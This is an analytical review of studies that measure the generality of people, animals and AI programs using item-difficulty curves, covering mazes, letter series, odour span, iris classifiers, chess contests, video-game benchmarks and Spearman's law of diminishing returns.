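| Mazes | Structure of the maze | 496 people | 0.31 |
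| Letter series | Levin's Kt | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 |
| Object recognition | Four visual properties of the picture | People, macaques and six neural networks | 0.54 |
| Odour span | Number of odours to remember | 10 rats | 0.28 |
| Iris flowers | Share of similar flowers from other species | 419 classifiers | 0.75 |
| Iris flowers, second measure | Number of questions needed to classify the flower | The same 419 classifiers | 0.84 |

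The last column doesn't rank rats below people or people below classifiers, because some of the difficulty scales suit their agents better than others.

### Mazes

Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes date from the 1950s, when psychologists used them to study the brain's frontal lobes. A player traces a route through a lattice marked with yellow dots, and passes if no other route would collect more. Researchers expect difficulty to depend on the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps, all of which they can measure before anyone plays. The 23 mazes ranged from 8.88 to 19.41 on the difficulty scale. According to the notes Hernández-Orallo published with the code, 530 people took the test. The analysis covers the 496 who supplied demographic details.

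Their mean γ of 0.31 is closer to a flat curve than it may look. The corresponding spread is 17% below that of a constant curve if γ is defined without a square root, and only 5% below if it is defined with the signed root. γ was negative for 66 people (13.31%), meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest these people used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as grabbing the nearest dots or staying near the middle.

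Luck could explain most of these cases. With only 23 items, a single slip can change a person's γ drastically. If the mazes are evenly spaced in difficulty, someone who fails only the two hardest has a γ of 1, but failing the easiest instead of the second hardest would lower it to 0. Even if all 496 people had the same true γ of 0.31 (without the root), chance would put roughly one in ten below zero and about one in twenty above 0.7. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that some individuals in their plot are very general, but we can't tell from one short test which of them would be very general if tested again.

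Small differences between groups need the same caution. Men had a slightly higher mean γ than women (0.32 against 0.29), but a larger share of men had a γ below zero (14.29% against 11.79%). Those percentages fit 43 of 301 men and 23 of 195 women, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Younger people were usually more general, and education made almost no difference.

The researchers also ran a factor analysis on the maze results and concluded that they have no dominant factor. No factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, far below the 40% that psychologists usually report for g. The researchers contrast this with the very general individuals in the plot. But the 40% figure is for whole tests, and single pass-or-fail items usually correlate much more weakly. If all the mazes correlated equally, a first principal component of 12.3% would imply correlations of about 0.08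 between them. Two tests of 23 such mazes each would still correlate at about 0.68, because luck on single items largely averages out. An analysis of single items can therefore give a low percentage even when there is a substantial common factor in solving mazes.

### Letter series

The letter-series test uses Levin's Kt as its difficulty scale, the most principled of the five. Test-takers supply the next letter in 20 of the items and a missing letter in the other 15. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took the answers of 48 people from earlier work and added 12 programs.

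For the people alone, mean γ was 0.45, so the amount of computer search a series requires at least roughly predicts how hard people will find it. The mean for people and programs together was 0.41, which implies about 0.25 for the programs.

We can infer little about programs in general from this gap, because six of the twelve programs each gave the same letter as the answer to every series. These six had low capability and, with one exception, low generality. The exception always answered "a", which happened to be right for a few of the easy series. Because its successes were concentrated among the easy series, it scored higher on generality than the others, though it was no better at finding patterns.

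Two better programs, repdiff and alternate, both work with arithmetic progressions. They reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. Arithmetic progressions occur in both easy and hard series, such as "a, d, g, j" and the harder "a, a, z, c, y, e, x". The programs therefore solved some difficult series of this kind, but they failed simpler ones that follow other rules. When the researchers plotted repdiff beside one of the people on 25 series, the program's curve rose and fell repeatedly, and the person had lower capability but higher generality.

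MagicHaskeller, a system that writes short programs to fit examples, was close to the middle of the human range in both capability and generality, although nobody designed it for letter series. The difference between people and programs here is therefore partly due to how broad their methods are.

Capabilities of 11 or 12 probably include credit for series below difficulty 7, which nobody attempted. The program repdiff failed on simple patterns, which is a reason not to give programs that credit automatically.

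### Object recognition

The object-recognition data came from Rajalingham and colleagues, who had compared primates and neural networks over millions of trials. In each trial, a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, appeared for a tenth of a second. The participant then saw two clear pictures, such as a zebra and a dromedary, and chose the one that matched. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated each picture's difficulty from four of its visual properties.

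The data included 240 results for each of eight agents: a pool of 1,472 people, a pool of five macaques, and six network designs. The people came first in both capability and generality, followed by the network GoogLeNet v3.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues doubt that this shows much about how capability and generality are related. The pictures cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so the test cuts off the most capable agents' curves before they finish falling, which makes those agents look more general.

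Guessing distorts the measure at the hard end of the curve. With two pictures to choose from, an agent that recognises nothing is still right half the time. If the results are plain proportions correct, an agent that recognised every object up to the middle of the scale and guessed beyond it would get a γ of only 0.67, or 0.82 with the signed root, because its lucky guesses on hard pictures would count as unevenness.

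A comparison on the easiest pictures avoids the first problem. At difficulties up to 2, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, and none of the networks did. The networks sometimes failed on pictures that should have been easy, which is the kind of weakness the measure is meant to detect. But 0.6 is not far above chance, and a difficulty scale that suits primate vision may rank the pictures wrongly for a network. The networks also date from 2018 or earlier, so the result doesn't describe current systems.

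There is better evidence that different primates can share one difficulty scale. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* compared how well marmosets, macaques and humans recognised each of the same pictures. The results correlated at 0.73 between marmosets and humans, 0.77 between macaques and humans, and 0.80 between marmosets and macaques. Two sets of human results from different experimental settings correlated at 0.90. The three species therefore find largely the same pictures hard. These correlations don't measure generality, because two species could agree on which pictures are hard even if one's success fell much more steeply with difficulty than the other's.

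### Odour span

In the odour span task, a rat finds food by choosing an odour it has not yet met in the session. The number of odours to remember grows with each trial. April, Bruce and Galizio ran the task with up to 72 odours, and each trial offered one old odour and one new one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues averaged these results across sessions of 36, 48 and 72 odours, grouped the trials in tens, and drew a curve for each of ten rats.

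Most of the curves were nearly flat, and mean γ was 0.28. For a rat that is right 90% of the time on average, a steady decline from about 98% to 82% gives that value if γ is defined without a square root. If γ is defined with the signed square root, a decline from 92% to 88% gives the same value.

A fixed memory span would give a very different curve. A rat that could hold only seven odours would be guessing in six of the seven groups of trials and would get only half of those right, whereas April and colleagues' rats were still right about 85% of the time at the end of a session. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a slight decline in success begins well before any supposed capacity and continues well after it, so a sharp cut-off in working-memory capacity is doubtful.

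The standard score for the task, "span length", assumes such a cut-off. It is the number of correct choices in a row from the start of the session, minus one. A rat that was right 85% of the time on every trial, however many odours it had met, would average 5.7 correct choices before its first mistake. Its span length would average about 4.7, even though its memory had shown no limit during the session. The area under its curve would be about 60 odours. This is a strong reason to plot the whole curve, whatever one thinks of γ.

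Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also infer that a rat may be very good on some trials and very bad on others of the same difficulty. Occasional lapses of attention would produce the same flat curve, and these data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Other sources raise similar doubts about memory span. *The protocol for assessing olfactory working memory capacity in mice* notes that rodents' accuracy stays well above chance even with many odours, whereas people's accuracy falls significantly in comparable research, where the tasks typically require them to keep recalling the items. ABC Lab, which ran the rat experiment, says on its page *Episodic-like Memory in the Odor Span Task (OST) and Radial Arm Maze* that rats remember fairly specific features of when and where an odour appeared. A rat that can recognise an odour from earlier in the session doesn't need to hold the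 whole list in mind. If rats do this, the number of odours is a poor measure of how hard a trial is, and we should expect a flat curve.

The rats may be finding the food by its smell rather than remembering which odours they have met. In *Evidence for novelty reward cross-cueing in the odor span task in rats*, researchers at the University of Saskatchewan put the new odour and the food in separate places, and the rats chose no better than chance. The rats also responded reliably to the food alone, but much less so when the researchers added unscented sand to its cup. A rat that smells the food has the same task on trial 70 as on trial 2. It is unknown whether April and colleagues' rats did this, but if they did, it would flatten their curves for reasons unrelated to memory.

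### Iris flowers

The iris data set, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, gives the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. A classifier has to name the species from those four measurements. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took results for 473 classifiers from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments. They removed the 54 with an accuracy below 0.35, which is about what guessing among three species would achieve, and kept the other 419. The removed classifiers would probably have had fairly flat curves, so the high mean γ describes only classifiers that had learned something.

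The study measured each flower's difficulty in two ways. The first, KDN, takes the ten flowers with the most similar measurements and calculates what proportion belong to another species. The second builds a decision tree, which sorts flowers into groups through a series of questions about their measurements, and counts the questions needed to reach the flower's group. Which classifiers performed best depended on the measure used.

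| Difficulty measure | Most capable classifier | Most general classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KDN | Neural network: Ψ = 0.797, S = 0.194 | Decision tree with naive Bayes: Ψ = 0.525, S = 0.113 |
| Tree depth | Linear discriminant: Ψ = 4.80, S = 0.379 | Support vector machine: Ψ = 4.65, S = 0.368 |

The spreads in the two rows have different units, so only comparisons within a row make sense. By tree depth, the most capable classifier and the most general one are nearly equal. By KDN they differ widely, and the more general one has much lower capability.

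The way KDN works helps explain this. A classifier that gives each flower the species of most of its ten nearest neighbours would be right whenever fewer than half of them belonged to another species, and wrong whenever more than half belonged to one other species. Its curve would be close to a step at 0.5. The most general classifier by KDN has a capability of 0.525 and a small spread, so its curve is fairly close to this step. The neural network gets more of the misleading flowers right, which raises its capability, but it doesn't get all of them right, which raises its spread. High generality on this scale can therefore mean that a classifier makes the same mistakes as a vote among neighbours.

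A flower's KDN also depends on the other 149 flowers and on how similarity is calculated, and its tree depth depends on the program that builds the tree. Neither measure depends on the results of the 419 classifiers, but each is based on a particular method of classification, so a classifier that works in a similar way will tend to do worse on the items that are hard by that measure.

Another weakness is that the flowers are spread unevenly across difficulty levels. One species, setosa, is easy to separate from the other two, so at least a third of the flowers have a KDN of zero or close to it. The remaining flowers are split among the harder levels, but each level counts equally towards the area under the curve. A few unusual flowers can therefore determine which of two good classifiers looks more general.

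### People against a learning program

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The letter series and object recognition comparisons both support this, though the first included programs that gave one fixed answer and the second covered a narrow range of difficulty. Another comparison in the same paper goes against it.

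Its data come from an experiment in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) with 20 staff and doctoral students at a university department. The players moved among three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, repeated fixed sequences of moves and left rewards or penalties in the cells they visited. The players had to work out from the rewards which character was which. Each person played seven games, with 350 moves in all. The program was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each situation and updates the estimates after every reward. It also played the seven games 20 times.

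On a scale from −1 to 1, people earned an average reward of 0.237 and the program earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured difficulty by writing the characters' moves as a string of digits, compressing it with ordinary software, and taking the length of the result. A repetitive sequence compresses well, so it counts as easy. In one of their examples, 26 digits compress to 19 characters. Reward fell as the compressed length rose, with a correlation of −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people.

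Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drew one curve from all 140 games played by people and another from all 140 played by the program. The two had similar capability, but the program was more general. Pooling the games favours the program, because differences in capability within a group add to its spread, and 20 people differ in ways that 20 runs of one algorithm do not. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave the same reason for the wider scatter in the people's rewards. Each person played seven games, just enough for an individual curve by the 2021 rule of thumb. Averaging the squared spreads of those curves would have kept differences in capability out of the comparison, though each person's spread would be very uncertain with only seven games.

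The test was uneven in other ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned the program's two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each over 1,000 practice sessions in similar environments. The program also started every game afresh, while people remembered earlier games, which the researchers suggest as a reason why complexity predicted people's rewards less well. If people improve from game to game, they may do better on a hard game late in the session than on an easy one at the start, so their success follows difficulty less closely. The program's higher generality on this test is therefore weak evidence about people. The humans' lead over the fixed-answer programs is similarly weak evidence about machines.

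### Later work

No later study seems to have applied capability and spread to people or animals, or to have repeated any of the five analyses on new data. Dhar and colleagues studied only AI models.

A related approach keeps the built-in difficulties but drops the single measure of generality. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) analyses agents that search for rewards in the Animal-AI Olympics, a set of simulated tasks modelled on animal experiments. It uses each task's features, such as the distance to the reward, to estimate an agent's visual ability and, separately, its navigation ability, which is measured in the same units as distance. The model also accounts for random error and a preference for left or right. The estimates can therefore indicate why two agents with equally scattered results fail, which the spread of their results can't.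 However, the researcher has to decide in advance which abilities the tasks require.

Checks of the 2021 results could start from the published code. The rat and object-recognition data may need their owners' permission, but the notes list no such restriction for the mazes, letter series or games against Q-learning.

The most useful check would be whether a person's generality is stable. None of the five analyses included two different tests taken by the same people, so we don't know whether someone who is general at mazes is also general at letter series. We don't even know whether the same person would have a similar γ on a second set of mazes. Splitting the 23 mazes into two sets of similar difficulty and correlating people's γ across them would give a first answer, but with so few items per set, the correlation would probably be low even if generality were a lasting trait.

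## Contests and batteries where difficulty is inferred from results

Video games and chess opponents don't come with a difficulty score. For data like these, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues infer difficulty from the agents' results, then draw the curves as before. They did this for chess programs, two collections of video games, a group of orangutans, and a battery of tasks that humans, chimpanzees and orangutans all took. Mean γ is high in nearly all of these cases, but much of that results from the method, because each agent's own successes help determine which tasks count as easy.

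### Five ways to infer difficulty

In a contest, each opponent is a task. Its difficulty is its average score against the whole field, so opponents that score higher count as harder.

Video games need a different approach because points aren't comparable across games. A score of 10,000 may be poor in one game, while 50 is excellent in another. One solution is to compare programs with a reference agent, such as a human player. A program passes a game if it scores at least as many points as the reference, and the game's difficulty is the percentage of programs that fail.

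Ranks use more of the information in the scores. Each task becomes several pass-or-fail items, such as beating a quarter, half or three quarters of the agents, and items that require a higher rank are harder. A reference distribution works the same way, except that the thresholds are fixed scores from another set of results, such as its quartiles.

The item response theory software that Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo used starts with a rough estimate of each agent's ability, such as the number of tasks it passed. It then finds the task difficulties and discriminations that best fit those estimates, uses them to re-estimate the abilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

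Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give rough minimum sizes for each method:

| Source of difficulty | Agents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average scores | 5 | The agents are the tasks |
| Share of agents below a reference agent | 20 | 20 |
| Ranks | 20 | 5 |
| Quantiles of a reference distribution | 1 | 5 |
| Item response theory | Well over 200 | 20 |

Only the reference distribution works when the data cover a single agent. The other four can score a new agent on its own only if the difficulties are kept fixed from an earlier pool of agents. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recommend keeping them fixed for competitions that use the same games every year, and re-estimating them when the entrants have changed a lot.

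### A chess championship, worked through

Nine programs played each other once at the 2015 World Computer Chess Championship in Leiden. Krabbenbos, van den Herik and Haworth (2015), in *WCCC 2015*, count 36 games, 10 of them drawn. The individual results are in ICGA's *WCCC 2015* (2015), a page by the association that organised the event. The champion, Jonny, did as follows:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Difficulty | Jonny's result |
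|---|---|---|---|
| Fridolin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Maverick | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The Baron | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Ginkgo | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Shredder | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hiarcs and Protector | 5 each | 5.5 | 0.75 (a win and a draw) |
| Komodo | 6.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Itself | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The last row and the extra half point of difficulty are a reconstruction. If every program gets half a point for an imaginary game against itself, and the curve runs from 1 at difficulty 0 to 0 at difficulty 9, the area under Jonny's curve is 7.25. M is 27.5, so the squared spread is 55 − 52.56 = 2.44 and Γ is 0.64. The area and Γ match the values of Ψ and Γ in Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report.

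Jonny beat its strongest rival but drew with two programs in the middle of the table, which is why its generality is modest. Komodo, the runner-up, lost only to Jonny and drew only with Hiarcs, and its Γ is 1.15. Fridolin, which lost every game, was the most general program, with a Γ of 2.28.

At the 2005 championship in Reykjavik, a single draw greatly lowered Zappa's Γ. Zappa won the tournament, winning every game except a draw with Fute, which lost all its other games and came last. Zappa's Γ was 0.28. The published figures imply that it would have been about 1.1 if Zappa had beaten Fute too.

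No program at Leiden beat one that finished above it, and most draws were between programs with similar scores. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore describe Leiden as the more general field in the caption to their plots. In their summary table, however, Reykjavik is the more general field, with a mean γ of 0.73 compared with 0.41 for Leiden. The correlation between γ and capability is 0.09 for Reykjavik and 0.32 for Leiden. Both Leiden figures are identical to those in the table's row for letter series.

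The 2018 figures for each program provide a check on this. Calculating γ without a square root gives Reykjavik a mean of 0.73 and a correlation of 0.09, both as published. The same calculation gives Leiden a mean of 0.85 and a correlation of about −0.5, so the Leiden row is almost certainly a copying error and the caption is right. A correlation of −0.5 among nine programs could easily be due to chance.

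The check also helps show which version of the faulty formula for γ was used. With the signed root, Reykjavik would have a mean of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.12, neither of which matches. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore seem to have left out the root, at least for chess, although their description of the rats' curves suggested they had included it. The calculations below also leave it out.

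### Why agents look general on their own scale

If a task's difficulty is the share of a pool of agents who fail it, the pool's average success on the task is one minus its difficulty. For example, if three quarters of the agents pass, the difficulty is 0.25 and the average success is 0.75. The pool's average curve is therefore always the straight line ψ = 1 − h, whether the agents are very capable, incapable or guessing at random.

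That line has a capability of 1/2 and a squared spread of 1/12. By the earlier formula for the average curve of a group,

mean of S² + variance of Ψ = 1/12.

If all the agents are equally capable, their squared spreads average 1/12 and their mean γ is 1 − (1/12)/(1/4), or 0.67. If their capabilities differ, the average squared spread is smaller and the mean γ is higher. The minimum of 0.67 is for an average weighted by Ψ(1 − Ψ), which gives less weight to agents near the ends of the scale. It applies when each curve runs from 1 at difficulty 0 to 0 at difficulty 1, as the chess curves do on their longer scale.

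In the earlier population, split evenly between word specialists and number specialists, everyone has a γ of 0 when difficulty is measured on a scale built into the problems. If difficulty is instead the share of people who fail, the same answers give every problem a difficulty of 0.5, and everyone solves half of them. Joining that one point to the ends of the scale gives a straight decline and a γ of 0.67.

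The same equation holds for the chess results. With n entrants, the scale runs from 0 to n, so the total is n²/12 instead of 1/12.

| Championship | Mean of S² | Variance of Ψ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik, 12 programs | 7.2 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Leiden, 9 programs | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.75 |

Differences in strength make up 40% of the total at Reykjavik and 61% at Leiden, which entirely explains why Leiden looks more general. The average capability is also fixed in advance at half the number of entrants. Jonny, Shredder and The Baron played in both championships, but these numbers can't show whether they improved in between. Hernández-Orallo warned in 2018 that the two fields aren't comparable.

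There is an awkward consequence for the comparison with Spearman. Under the simplifying assumptions used earlier, the average correlation between tests is the variance of Ψ as a share of this total, which a results-based scale fixes in advance. If r is that share, the weighted average of γ is

2 / (3 − r).

With many tasks, r is close to the average correlation between them. The pool's mean generality is then the average correlation in another form, so it isn't independent evidence about general intelligence. Individual values of γ still add information, since two agents with the same average score can differ in how uneven their results are across tasks.

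### Atari games and a competition for game-playing programs

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's 2018 study applied item response theory to two benchmarks. The first, the Arcade Learning Environment, is a collection of Atari 2600 console games. The researchers gathered results on 49 of these games for about 40 learning programs, most of them variants of deep Q-networks, which learn from the screen by trial and error. The second, the General Video Game AI competition, tests programs on games that the programs' designers haven't seen, and lets the programs try out moves in a simulator before playing. In 2015 it had 23 entrants. Each made five attempts at each of five levels in 49 games, for a total of 28,175 trials.

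The model needs each result to be a pass or a fail. On Atari, a program passed a game by matching or beating a human score. In the competition, it passed a level by winning at least as often as it lost. The researchers had to drop every item on which all the programs had the same result, because the model can't be fitted to those items. They dropped eight Atari games, including *Ms. Pacman*, where no program matched the human score, and *Krull*, where all of them did. They kept 154 of the competition's 245 levels. This removes the easiest and hardest items for these programs, which are needed to plot the two ends of a curve of success against difficulty.

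Some of the estimates are hard to believe. The difficulties of the competition levels run from −29.58 to 84.53, on a scale where most programs' abilities should lie between about −2 and 2. Discriminations go up to 123. With only 23 programs, it can easily happen that every program above some ability passes a level and every program below it fails, and the fitted curve is then almost vertical. Both benchmarks have far fewer agents than the 200 in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' later rule of thumb. The researchers did check the fit of their models and found no reason to reject any.

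Four of the 41 remaining Atari games and six of the 154 competition levels had negative discrimination, which means that weaker programs were more likely to pass them than stronger ones. The study gives *Tennis* the highest difficulty of all the Atari games, 8.22, with a discrimination of −0.13. It repeats the benchmark designers' explanation that a program needs fairly elaborate play to win any points at *Tennis* but can avoid heavy losses by never serving.

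But *Tennis* isn't the hardest game in any ordinary sense. When discrimination is negative, a high difficulty parameter means that most programs pass. For a program of average ability, θ = 0, the formula gives a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.13 × 8.22)) = 0.74

of matching the human score. The same applies to a level of *Factory manager* that the study describes as the third most difficult in the competition. An average program would pass it 96% of the time.

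Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo left items with negative discrimination out of their curves. Test designers normally do this, but a game that weak programs pass and strong ones fail is direct evidence that the strong ones aren't general. They themselves warn against deleting items with low discrimination just to make the agents look more general.

The researchers compared generality with "regularity", the reciprocal of a program's overall variance. AIJim, a competition entrant that tries many sequences of moves in the simulator, and DDQN Rank, an Atari program, were general but not regular. NovTea, a planning program that ignores situations too similar to ones it has already considered, was regular but had medium to low generality. The researchers connect this with NovTea's tuning for the competition, since AIJim's method works in many other areas.

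| Correlation between | Atari | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity and generality | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Ability and regularity | −0.68 | −0.84 |
| Ability and generality | −0.16 | −0.03 |

A program that fails nearly everything has little variance, which probably explains much of the middle row. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo took the last row as reassurance that programs hadn't got better at these benchmarks by becoming less general. This evidence is weak because, with only a few bins, the slope they used as a stand-in for generality depends mostly on the two points on either side of a score of 0.5. After the exclusions there were 37 Atari games, too few for the minimum of four bins with ten games each.

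### Games and primates in the 2021 analysis

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues returned to both benchmarks in 2021 and added data on primates. *General cognitive abilities in orangutans (Pongo abelii and Pongo pygmaeus)* (Damerius, Burkart and colleagues, 2019) supplied the orangutan results. The Primate Cognition Test Battery comes from a 2007 study by Herrmann and colleagues that compared humans with other apes.

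| Data | Source of difficulty | Mean γ |
|---|---|---|
| Atari: 23 programs and a human, 45 games | Human reference score | 0.88 |
| The same | Ranks | 0.83 |
| Video game competition: 23 programs, 49 games | Ranks | 0.78 |
| 53 orangutans, five tasks about the physical world | Ranks | 0.74 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery: humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference distribution | 0.91 |

When difficulty is inferred from ranks, part of a high mean γ is guaranteed. An agent that beats three quarters of the others at a task also beats half of them, so its results on any one task form a perfect step, even if it got its score by luck. Capability is the agent's average rank, as a fraction of the pool, and spread is the standard deviation of its ranks across tasks. An agent with random ranks would have a γ of about 0.67.

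For the orangutans the minimum is slightly higher. With only five tasks, some animals get better average ranks than others by chance, so r is about 1/5 even if the tasks have nothing in common. The expected mean is then 2/2.8, or 0.71. The observed 0.74 corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.12. A mean γ of 0.74 is therefore very weak evidence that these orangutans have general ability, though they may well have some.

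The two video-game results with ranks are more convincing. With 45 or more games, random ranks would give a mean of about 0.67 or 0.68, so 0.83 and 0.78 show that programs that did well at some games tended to do well at others. That is a statement about the pool, of the kind a correlation table also provides. (The human in the Atari data passes every game when the human score is the reference, simply because a score always equals itself.)

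The 0.91 for primates is harder to interpret because the value depends on how wide the reference distribution is. If an animal's results were spread evenly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a very mixed reference group, its γ would be 0.99. Against a reference group of animals much like itself, the same results might run from the bottom of the distribution to the top, and γ would be 0.67.

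### How much independence is left

A reference distribution is useful because it stops the agents under test from affecting one another's scores. But if the distribution comes from real results, the scale still depends on the agents that produced them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore overstate its benefit when they say that only built-in difficulties and the reference distribution avoid population effects.

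Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo say openly that all four indicators in their own study depend on the population. They find it natural that a chess player's rating depends on the other players, but harder to accept that a program's measured ability at a single-player game can change when another program is added to the data. Hernández-Orallo also notes that even a good player would struggle to look general in matching pennies, where a player guesses whether the opponent has chosen heads or tails, if many of the opponents played at random, because a random player breaks even on average against everybody.

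Dhar and colleagues avoid these problems by defining difficulty so that it increases with the resources a task needs. Nobody has such a scale for Atari games. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo doubted that a simple feature, such as the number of characters on the screen, would help much, and thought that general theoretical measures would take too much computation.

Fixed difficulties are the best available compromise. If a newcomer had no part in setting the scale, its curve doesn't have to fall, and its γ on pass-or-fail tasks can be anything from −1 to +1. A high γ is then a real finding, but only relative to the pool that set the scale. The test would suit programs that train by playing against themselves. Hernández-Orallo suggests checking whether such a program keeps beating weak opponents as it gets better against strong ones, and its curve against a fixed set of opponents would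 show this directly.

When calculating the difficulties faced by an agent already in a pool, a tester can leave out that agent's own results. Coin-tossers would then do equally well on easy and hard tasks, as they should. This doesn't help with ranks, because the steps within each task remain. For ranks, the tester can instead shuffle the agents' scores separately on each task, recalculate γ, repeat this many times, and see how far the real value exceeds the shuffled ones. Of the datasets discussed here, the notes Hernandez-Orallo published with the code list only the orangutan data as possibly needing the original researchers' permission, so anyone could try this on the others.

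## Population studies: does the general factor weaken among the most capable?

Spearman's law of diminishing returns goes back to a comparison he described in 1927. He divided people who had taken several tests into normal-ability and low-ability groups, and calculated the correlations between the tests separately for each group. The correlations averaged 0.47 in the normal group and 0.78 in the low group, so g seemed to account for much more of the variation among the less able.

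Spearman thought of g as mental energy and borrowed his explanation from economics. The more energy a person already has, he wrote, "the less advantage accrues to his ability from further increments of it". Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, compare this to weightlifting. Extra strength helps a weak person a lot in lifting a moderately heavy weight, but a strong person could have lifted it anyway.

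### The human evidence

Detterman and Daniel revived the law in 1989 with results from two Wechsler intelligence tests, one for children and one for adults. They grouped people by their scores on one subtest, Information, and averaged the correlations within each group. Fogarty and Stankov quote the results:

| Ability group | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.37 |
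| Third | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Highest | 0.22 | 0.26 |

About two thirds of the fall in the correlations in each column comes between the lowest group and the next. The correlations change much less among the higher groups, and don't fall at all between the top two. This fits Detterman and Daniel's explanation better than Spearman's. They argued that a deficit in some central mental process limits all the processes that rely on it, so people with such a deficit do about equally badly at everything, while other people can be good at some things and poor at others. If that is right, the law is mainly about people with very low scores, and has little to do with how average people differ from brilliant ones.

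Other studies have found smaller differences. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren who took eight aptitude tests. When researchers split the children by verbal reasoning, the first principal component of the other seven tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among low scorers and 36.2% among high scorers. If all seven tests correlated equally, those percentages would correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested between 800 and 4,000 British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component was larger in the less able half at every age and in both sexes, but most of the differences were not significant.

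The broadest summary is Blum and Holling's (2017) *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, a meta-analysis of 408 studies published over a hundred years. Tests correlated less with each other and loaded less on g as ability rose, and the size of this effect barely changed over the century.

Later studies have not settled whether the general factor (g) weakens among the most capable. Breit, Brunner and Preckel (2020), in *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence*, looked for the effect in two large samples and found little evidence of it in the second. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), an analysis of the Wechsler tests by Breit and other colleagues, calls the earlier evidence inconclusive. According to PsyPost's *How age and ability alter the structure of human intelligence*, that analysis found g to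 be much weaker in highly capable people. The researchers want IQ scores to carry margins of error that depend on a person's age and ability.

Correlations between tests probably tend to be lower in more capable groups, but it is much less clear that this is because of how capable people's minds work.

### Other reasons for weaker correlations

The psychologist Arthur Jensen objected that the more capable groups in these studies usually vary less in capability. If the standard deviation of capability is halved and each person stays equally uneven, the correlation between tests falls from 0.78 to 0.47 by the earlier formula. The smaller variation could therefore account for the whole difference Spearman found.

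Another possible cause is a disturbance that affects some people's test scores more than others', such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) added such a disturbance to simulated scores, and this was enough to produce the law. Someone who is ill on the day does worse on every test, so illness both moves people into the low-scoring group and strengthens the correlations between tests within it.

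Fogarty and Stankov attribute the pattern to ordinary tests being too easy to separate able people from one another. They predicted that the pattern would reverse on hard enough tests. From 141 boys at an Australian private school, they picked 25 with scores equivalent to an IQ above 112 and 20 with scores equivalent to an IQ below 88. The boys took four tests, two of perception and two of reasoning. They also took the tests two at a time, for instance studying a figure while listening to a sequence of tones. Both groups took the same tests, although Hernández-Orallo describes the experiment as giving harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the other.

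When the boys did two tests at once, their overall scores on the perception pair and the reasoning pair correlated at 0.44 in the able group and −0.02 in the other group. For single tests, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.00. This is the reverse of Spearman's pattern, but the samples are tiny. Fogarty and Stankov report that the difference for paired tests is just significant on a one-sided test, with a z of 1.70. The usual formula for comparing two correlations gives about 1.52, below the 1.64 required for significance.

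Fogarty and Stankov's second study used tests that are easy for everyone, such as checking whether two numbers are the same, so people differed mostly in speed. The first component accounted for 60% of the variance among 28 high scorers and 58% among 29 low scorers. Fogarty and Stankov conclude that tests correlate wherever they discriminate between people, and that the law needs no other explanation. Their results are compatible with this conclusion but too few to establish it. They also doubt that any of their participants had an IQ below 80, whereas Detterman and Daniel found most of the effect among the lowest scorers.

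Newer methods don't need to split people into groups. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, a study of children, explains the technique, which adds a squared term to the usual model:

test score = b × g + c × g² + other influences.

If c is negative, each extra unit of g adds less to the score than the one before, which is almost exactly Spearman's idea. But a test that is too easy also produces a negative c, because extra ability can't improve a perfect score. Combining hundreds of studies doesn't solve this problem if most of them used tests that were too easy.

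### General people on easy tests

In his 2018 report, Hernández-Orallo argues that easy tests would produce Spearman's pattern even if everybody were perfectly general. For example, if a group of perfectly general people has limits evenly spaced from 0 to 10, two items with difficulties of 4 and 6 have pass rates of 60% and 40% and correlate at 0.67. In an abler group with the same spread of capability, from 3.5 to 13.5, the pass rates are 95% and 75%, and the correlation is only 0.40. If we give the abler group items 3.5 units harder, the correlation goes back up to 0.67.

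Hernández-Orallo adds that the pattern would not appear if people's success did not depend on difficulty, so the law would be indirect evidence that people are general. Neither half of the argument always holds.

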